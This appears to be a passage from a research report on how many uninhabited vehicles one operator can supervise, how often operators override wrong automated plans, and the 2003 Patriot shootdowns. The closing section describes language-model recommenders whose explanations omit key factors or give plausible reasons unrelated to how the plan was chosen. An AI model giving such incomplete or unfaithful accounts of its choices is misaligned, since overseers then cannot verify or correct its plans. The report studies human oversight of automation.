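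Operators who have time to check recommendations can still miss mistakes. Fifteen vehicles would produce 180 recommendations an hour. In 2023, participants with the more reliable recommender and the fuller display caught 65% of the wrong recommendations. At that rate, if 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the operator would accept about six wrong plans an hour.

### What experienced operators managed

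Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because "control" can mean different kinds of work. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) concluded from a series of studies with experienced military drone operators that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control the missions and cameras of only three.

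"Supervise" here meant monitoring the health of each aircraft's systems, such as its engine and communications. Five operators with four to seven years of experience started with five simulated aircraft. They could see the data for only one aircraft at a time and had to compare 13 readings with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per aircraft, so checking all five would take 25 minutes. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average.

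Porat and colleagues then put all the aircraft on screen together and had the software mark abnormal readings. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. The results were similar with ten aircraft. But operators were no faster at finding the source of a fault or noticing that an aircraft had left its route.

The software had made it much easier to notice that something was wrong, but no easier to diagnose the problem. Checking ten aircraft at two minutes each would still take 20 minutes, so the quick detections must have come mostly from the warnings. An operator who can respond to warnings from fifteen aircraft can't necessarily verify fifteen plans, especially if the warnings come from the same software that missed a problem in the plan.

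Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the same five people did each version of the task, at least a month apart. Once operators reached the limit of three aircraft for missions and cameras, Porat and colleagues compared one operator with a team handling the same number. Teams generally did better, but not when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because one person then had no need to coordinate with anyone.

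The number of vehicles can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. After a small decrease in the number of drones, participants tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower.

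This suggests that losing two drones might not immediately make an operator's job feel easier. When the number of drones changed by eight or more, these differences in workload mostly disappeared, but people became less accurate after large increases. The evidence is preliminary, since Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors without significance tests. Their participants, recruited online, also didn't assign vehicles or judge advice, so a clip with 24 drones tests how well people can watch a group, which is only a small part of supervising one.

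### Commanding a hundred vehicles at once

People have commanded much larger groups by giving orders to the group as a whole. The best-known trials were in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which teams took swarms of small air and ground robots to urban training sites.

*Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the workload of one team's swarm commander during the final field exercise. The estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The paper concludes that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions. This is good evidence that such missions are possible, but it comes from one commander, and completing a mission doesn't show how many individual mistakes the commander noticed.

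The commander of a swarm also shares its supervision with other people. Another team's account of OFFSET, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes five roles developed over five large field experiments. The swarm commander followed the mission on the control software without directly commanding the robots, and a swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics. A health engineer monitored the network and the individual robots, and the operator could ask the engineer to command single robots or investigate errors. A field operations officer and support staff handled the equipment. A ratio of one operator to 100 robots would leave out most of these people.

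The division of labour makes sense because a larger swarm creates more problems with individual robots but doesn't need more group orders. Suppose an operator gives the swarm one order every five minutes and each order takes a minute. This uses 20% of the operator's time, whether the swarm has ten robots or a hundred. If each robot also needs a minute of individual help every two hours, ten robots would take about 8% of one person's time and a hundred would take 83%. One person doing both jobs for a hundred robots would need 103% of the available time, but could manage comfortably if a health engineer handled the individual problems. These figures are invented, but the same pattern would appear whenever orders go to the whole group and robots fail one at a time.

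Hunt and colleagues describe the aim of such interfaces as "scale invariance", meaning an operator can manage a swarm of any size because the display leaves out the details of each robot. They add that operators often still need access to individual robots, for example to diagnose faults, and that no single swarm size is manageable for every task.

In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues on decentralised control, operators told a mixed group of vehicles which areas to search and which tasks to include. The vehicles then divided the tasks among themselves by bidding. Each vehicle's bid was based on how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Four vehicles could divide up ten tasks this way in under a second.

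Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. For example, an operator might know that an unsearched valley is a likely hiding place, but couldn't time four routes as quickly or precisely as the software. The experiment supports giving people the decisions they can improve.

It also changes what they approve. An operator who sends the group to the valley has judged the goal, but hasn't checked whether the vehicle that won the bid has enough fuel or is leaving another site uncovered. Checking separate plans for 100 vehicles, at 13.5 seconds each, would take 22.5 minutes. If the swarm replans every five minutes, the operator would have checked less than a quarter of the plans before they changed.

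An operator can still make some decisions one at a time when supervising a large group. In the same system, an operator had to confirm that each target was hostile and approve releasing a weapon. The number of checks depends on how many targets the group finds, which may be far smaller than the number of vehicles. One person could plausibly command a hundred vehicles and check every strike if strikes were rare, but probably not if the group found twenty targets at once.

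### Ratios in practice in 2025 and 2026

Approved civilian ratios are much lower than the largest military claims. The Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones (Part 107) bar one person from piloting more than one at a time without a waiver. Drone companies have announced approvals for one pilot to operate up to four drones at once. Such an approval shows that the regulator accepted the safety arrangements for a particular operation, but it doesn't establish whether the pilot checks the software's choices. Many of these flights also follow routes planned in advance.

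The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate groups of attack drones. They usually used three drones at a time, and the largest group was eight. A crew of three, including a planner and a navigator, ran the mission, so there was usually one person per drone, counting the whole crew. According to the report, the same work would otherwise have taken nine people. This is evidence from combat that the software reduced the number of people needed, but it doesn't include a measure of how often anyone corrected the software.

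The Pentagon's recent announcements mostly describe what it wants to buy. In January 2026, it launched a $100 million prize contest for software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a group of drones. The contest does not establish how many drones one person can supervise.

Chinese state television claimed the same month that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. The broadcast is weak evidence for the number. Even if the number is accurate, launching 200 drones and giving them a shared task would resemble the OFFSET exercises more than it would resemble supervising four aircraft with separate plans. To compare the claim with the other ratios, we would need to know how many people supported the soldier, how many drones needed individual help, and which of the drones' decisions the soldier could see in time to change.

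## Do the laboratory findings hold in real operations?

Reports from the field rarely record how often operators corrected the software, so most of what we know about acceptance and override comes from laboratory tasks. These tasks leave out much of the real job. Some omissions probably make participants look better at catching wrong advice than working operators are, and others may make them look worse.

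### What the standard task leaves out

The table compares the UV management task with a typical operation. The last column is a prediction in each case.

| In the laboratory | In operations | Likely effect on the laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Students with 20 practice missions | Trained operators | Unclear: operators may check more skilfully but trust a familiar system more |
| Two vehicles to choose from | Several | Overstates how often people correct a mistake |
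| One decision at a time | Overlapping decisions and other work | Overstates checking |
| The right answer after every mission | Often no answer at all | Overstates how well people know the recommender's reliability |
| Errors in 10 to 35% of cases | Possibly far fewer | Overstates the share of errors caught |
| Errors of a few known kinds | Unfamiliar errors | Overstates the share of errors caught |
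| A small bonus at stake | Equipment and lives | May understate checking when there is time for it |

Most of these differences suggest that operators in the field would catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations than students do, but one large effect in the opposite direction could outweigh several small ones.

Overriding is unusually easy when there are only two options. A participant who correctly rejects Plan A knows that Plan B is right. In the harbour, an operator who rejects aircraft 2 still has to choose among five other vehicles. If operators catch 70% of wrong recommendations and then pick the best replacement 60% of the time, they correct only 42% of the wrong recommendations.

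Operators may also be out of practice at choosing. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which people's workload fell and their routine performance improved as automation did more of a task, but they became worse at taking over when the automation failed.

Participants learn from feedback after every mission which of the recommender's mistakes they missed. Without that feedback, operators can judge a recommender only by how often they disagree with it. Suppose it is wrong 10 times in 100, and an operator catches 6 of those mistakes but also rejects 5 good recommendations. The operator will think it was wrong 11 times, which is nearly right, even though the operator misjudged 9 recommendations. Another operator who catches the same 6 mistakes and never rejects good advice will think it was wrong only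 6 times. Without feedback, operators could therefore trust the recommender too much or too little.

A mistake in the field can create more work, whereas one in the laboratory has no effect on the next mission. *Understanding Is Key*, a paper on trust in a real-world automation system, notes that overloaded operators are more likely to stop using automation after it makes a wrong decision that causes them more problems. It also describes experiments in which people used unreliable automation to run a simulated pasteurisation plant when they couldn't manage it by hand. One bad plan might therefore make an operator reject later good ones, unless they are too busy to work without the recommendations.

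The UV management task also puts all the information on one screen. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer evaluated a task display for teams operating several vehicles and found that people needed easier access to important vehicle details. They redesigned the display to show those details without making people open each task. Checking takes more effort with every extra click, so operators with a worse layout may check less than students who have everything in view.

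Training is unlikely to remove these problems entirely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system so rarely that failures result, and notes that researchers have observed it in experts and novices. A trained operator may check faster and more accurately than a student, but may also check less often after watching the recommender succeed for months.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

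A recommender in service might be wrong once in a hundred or a thousand recommendations. As errors get rarer, an operator who responds sensibly to the odds will accept more advice that looks doubtful. The table shows how large this effect could be for the first operator in the earlier signal detection example (d′ = 1.79), assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that the operator uses the best possible threshold.

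| Recommender is right | Best response bias (c) | Wrong advice overridden | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | −0.35 | 71% | 11% |
| 80% | −0.77 | 55% | 5% |
| 90% | −1.23 | 37% | 2% |
| 99% | −2.57 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

With a 99% reliable recommender, this operator would override almost nothing, even though their ability to tell good plans from wrong ones has not changed. If accepting a wrong plan did 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best criterion c would return to zero, and the operator would override about 81% of wrong plans. In every 100 recommendations, however, they would reject about 18 good plans and, on average, less than one wrong plan.

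Checks that give clearer answers would reduce this trade-off, and they matter more as errors get rarer. An operator with a d′ of 4 who treats both kinds of error as equally bad could override about 80% of the wrong advice from a 99% reliable recommender while rejecting fewer than one in a thousand good recommendations.

Real operators probably shift their thresholds less than the table suggests. Pharmer and colleagues note that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than its reliability warrants. Operators may therefore catch more of the rare errors than predicted, but also reject more good advice.

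The calculation also assumes that operators stay equally alert, which is unlikely. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews evidence that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. It adds that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

Laboratory participants get much more practice at finding errors than operators do. A student who completes 150 missions with an 80% reliable recommender sees about 30 wrong recommendations in roughly two hours. An operator who receives 180 recommendations an hour from a 99.9% reliable recommender would see one wrong recommendation about every five and a half hours.

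### Experiments with fewer errors

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once. One display was right 70% of the time, another 85% and the third 95%. Participants detected a similar share of the failures on each display, and were worse at detecting failures when their workload was high.

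Eye tracking may explain why reliability made so little difference. Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, which Foroughi and colleagues interpret as a sign that people trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if all three displays became more reliable. It suggests that an operator who uses a good recommender for aircraft and a poor one for boats might check both equally often, even though the poor one needs more attention.

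Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In a miss, the software doesn't flag something it should, and in a false alarm, it flags something it shouldn't. A false alarm at least gives the operator something to examine. Tasks in which people accept or reject advice also always give them something to examine, so we can probably learn little from these tasks about whether operators would notice a dinghy that the recommender never reports.

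Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested much rarer failures in *Near-Perfect Automation*. Seventy-three participants monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made two mistakes.

| The automation's mistake | Participants who identified it | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One miss | 34% | 23 to 45% |
| One false alarm | 67% | 56 to 78% |

The intervals are calculated from the published percentages. They are wide because each participant had only one chance to catch each kind of mistake.

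Participants who detected a failure trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed it trusted it more. An operator who misses an error in the field may also count it as another success, and so be less likely to check next time.

This experiment shows that people can easily miss rare failures. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from their rarity, because no group did the same task with frequent failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

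The evidence is therefore mixed on whether detection falls steadily as errors get rarer. Settling the question with a realistic error rate would take many hours or many participants. One person would need about 20,000 recommendations to see 20 errors from a 99.9% reliable recommender, which would take 75 hours at 13.5 seconds each. Researchers can instead show many people one error each, but they would need roughly 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference between groups that catch 34% and 50% of errors.

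### Ten pilots and four drones over a wildfire

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a 2024 NASA simulation that came closer to real work. Ten certified drone pilots supervised four drones mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cleared around it. The pilots averaged 115 hours with civilian drones, and all but one had also flown crewed aircraft.

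Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes, two with an automated assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score reached 50, it recommended a plan, such as sending a drone back to base. Pilots could carry out the plan, change it, choose another, or ask why the assistant recommended it.

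| Measure | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather problem | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to first action, battery problem | 43 s | 78 s |
| Average time to first action, weather problem | 34 s | 67 s |
| Workload rating | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness rating (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
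| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. However, most pilots working without the assistant failed to notice the battery problem, and the paper gives no significance test for the number who acted. Exact tests calculated for this reference from the published counts, comparing each pilot with and without the assistant, give p = .008 for the battery problem and p = .06 for the weather. These results suggest that the assistant helped pilots respond, at least to the battery problem, which was less obvious.

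The response times could not show this well, because they exclude pilots who never acted. When pilots had no assistant, the average for the battery problem came from only two of them.

Ten people are also too few to rule out useful differences in the ratings. When each person tries both conditions, a study with ten participants has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, but only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference half that size. The researchers described the study as exploratory and recommended more participants and trials.

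Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended plan in both trials with the assistant, and the tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. The paper describes no wrong recommendations, so these results are evidence that pilots use good advice but don't show whether they would override bad advice. The trust ratings are also of limited help, because pilots rated trust at 4.33 even without the assistant, and Dulchinos and colleagues suspect they may have been rating the whole ground station.

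### Small samples of military operators

Some of the experiments described earlier tested military personnel, who are closer to the intended users than students are. The table shows the smallest difference each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting if every participant tried both conditions. The differences are in standard deviations of the change between a person's two scores.

| Participants | Number | Smallest detectable difference | Evidence about wrong advice |
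|---|---|---|---|
| Military drone operators (Porat and colleagues) | 5 | 1.7 | Measured detection of faults, not acceptance of plans |
| Army aviators (Vogl and colleagues) | 24 | 0.6 | Main measures did not include rejecting bad advice |
| Cadets and officers (Salatino and colleagues) | 28 in the analysis of attacks | 0.55 | Reported how often people attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice |

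The MIT experiment on automatic firing compared groups of only three people, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about three standard deviations. An experiment in which 73 students each tried both displays had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations.

These experiments can reveal problems that students might never encounter, such as how long it takes to diagnose a fault. But their null results are weak evidence, and none of them gives a good estimate of how often military operators override wrong plans. At the 2018 workshop covered in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings described a small experiment on Army drones. Partly automating the flying helped people under normal conditions. It could slow them down during a simulated accident, though they did no worse than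 with manual control. This suggests that benefits measured on routine missions may not carry over to emergencies.

### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for decades and helped investigate the incidents. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that US units fired on 11 targets: the two aircraft and nine ballistic missiles.

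*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch (management by consent). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception).

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reports that the battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no response. The crew then fired in self-defence.

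After this, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. But radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley explains that the interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 nearby.

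The Tornado shootdown is the clearer case of deferring to automated classification. The crew that fired on the F/A-18 also relied on a false track, but the immediate problem was that the director did not realise, or did not remember, what the system would do next. An operator supervising vehicles could make the same mistake by restoring a radio link without realising that a waiting plan would then start.

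Hawley found good evidence that crews had learned to trust the system too much. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. The Army emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and training relied on fixed drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

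Overtrust was not the only cause. In a statement in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, a British minister blamed the Tornado's failed identification system, Patriot's broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and weak rules of engagement. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

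The crews also had little independent information to check the system against. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that identification equipment performed very poorly and that air defence systems did not share enough data, so a battery could be largely on its own. Telling its crew to be more sceptical might have made them hesitate over real missiles without helping them recognise friendly aircraft.

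Even highly accurate software could have produced a high proportion of false alarms in these conditions. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Software that correctly classified every missile and 99.99% of the flights would still have mistaken about four friendly flights for missiles, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong.

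In the actual war, 9 of the 11 decisions to fire (82%) were right, which is similar to the reliability of many laboratory recommenders. This figure leaves out any false alerts that crews rejected. "Reliability" also needs a clear definition, because crews could see the system track thousands of friendly aircraft correctly and conclude that it was nearly perfect, although a much larger share of its rare missile alerts might be wrong.

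Patriot engagements are only partly comparable to managing uninhabited vehicles. Patriot crews had to identify a possible threat to themselves within seconds, and they could not undo a successful intercept. An operator choosing a surveillance aircraft usually has more time, and a wrong choice usually does less harm. We also cannot tell from two accidents how often crews deferred to the system without knowing how many classifications they checked and how many false ones they overrode.

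The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for. Practising with known errors may not prepare operators well for new ones.

### When the recommender is a learned system

The recommender in the UV management task makes only a few kinds of mistake, and its fuller display shows the figures that produced the advice. A recommender that has learned from data may make more kinds of mistake, and its display may not show what produced the advice. The same is true of a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text that can write a plan in ordinary language. The Pentagon's 2026 contest for turning spoken-style orders into drone instructions makes such recommenders a practical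 concern.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) contrasts learned systems with older software that follows rules written by people. Rule-based software can fail in situations its rules don't cover. A learned system can also misidentify deliberately altered data with high confidence, or learn something its designers didn't intend. At the 2018 workshop, Cummings gave the example of a computer vision system that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a few pieces of tape on it.

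Those particular weaknesses may have changed since then, but they show why an operator can't assume that a learned system and a person will find the same cases difficult. In the harbour, camera software might label the dinghy as a buoy, and the recommender could then produce a consistent plan for a harbour with no dinghy. An operator who compares the plan with a map that uses the same label will find nothing wrong, and would have to look at the camera picture to catch the error.

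Operators may be able to learn when an unfamiliar recommender fails with the right information. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants judged whether a proposed route was safe, saw the AI's verdict, then made a final decision. Ninety people worked with an AI that was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition they had not been told about.

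Groups that saw information about dust storms, satellites and the angle of entry before the recommendation made better judgements and were better at working out when the AI failed. Srivastava and colleagues present this as a benefit of showing the context first. However, the comparison groups never saw this information, so the benefit may come from having it rather than from seeing it first.

The experiment is encouraging, but it only partly resembles work with a real learned system. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and made it fail under one consistent condition. Each participant judged only ten landings, with no time limit, and each phase had 90 people split among six groups. Operators would find it much harder to learn the limits of a recommender whose failures follow no simple pattern.

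Language models create another problem for transparent displays because their explanations can omit important factors. Suppose a model recommends aircraft 2 with the explanation that it is the closest and has a working camera. Both statements are true, but the explanation omits the low battery and the unwatched gate. A missing factor is easier to spot on the laboratory display, which has a fixed place for each capability. With free text, the operator has to remember which factors should be there.

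The model's explanation may not describe how it reached its plan. The model might favour aircraft 2 because it comes first in the list, then generate plausible reasons for the choice. An operator who checks those reasons would not be checking what led to the choice. Asking the model to give coverage more weight might also change its explanation without reliably changing how it chooses, whereas changing the weights in a scheduler's formula does change how the scheduler chooses.

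An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose 70% of a model's wrong plans come with an explanation that contains at least one false statement, and operators spot 90% of those cases. They would catch 63% of the wrong plans. Even if they spotted every false statement, checking explanations this way would catch only 70%, because the explanations for the other 30% contain nothing false.

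Designers could address this limit by having separate software calculate each plan's battery use, arrival time and gaps in coverage from the raw data. The operator would then check these predicted results, regardless of the reasons the model gave for the plan. This would catch the mistake with aircraft 2, but not one that depends on something the software doesn't calculate, such as a commander's wish to keep aircraft away from a hospital.
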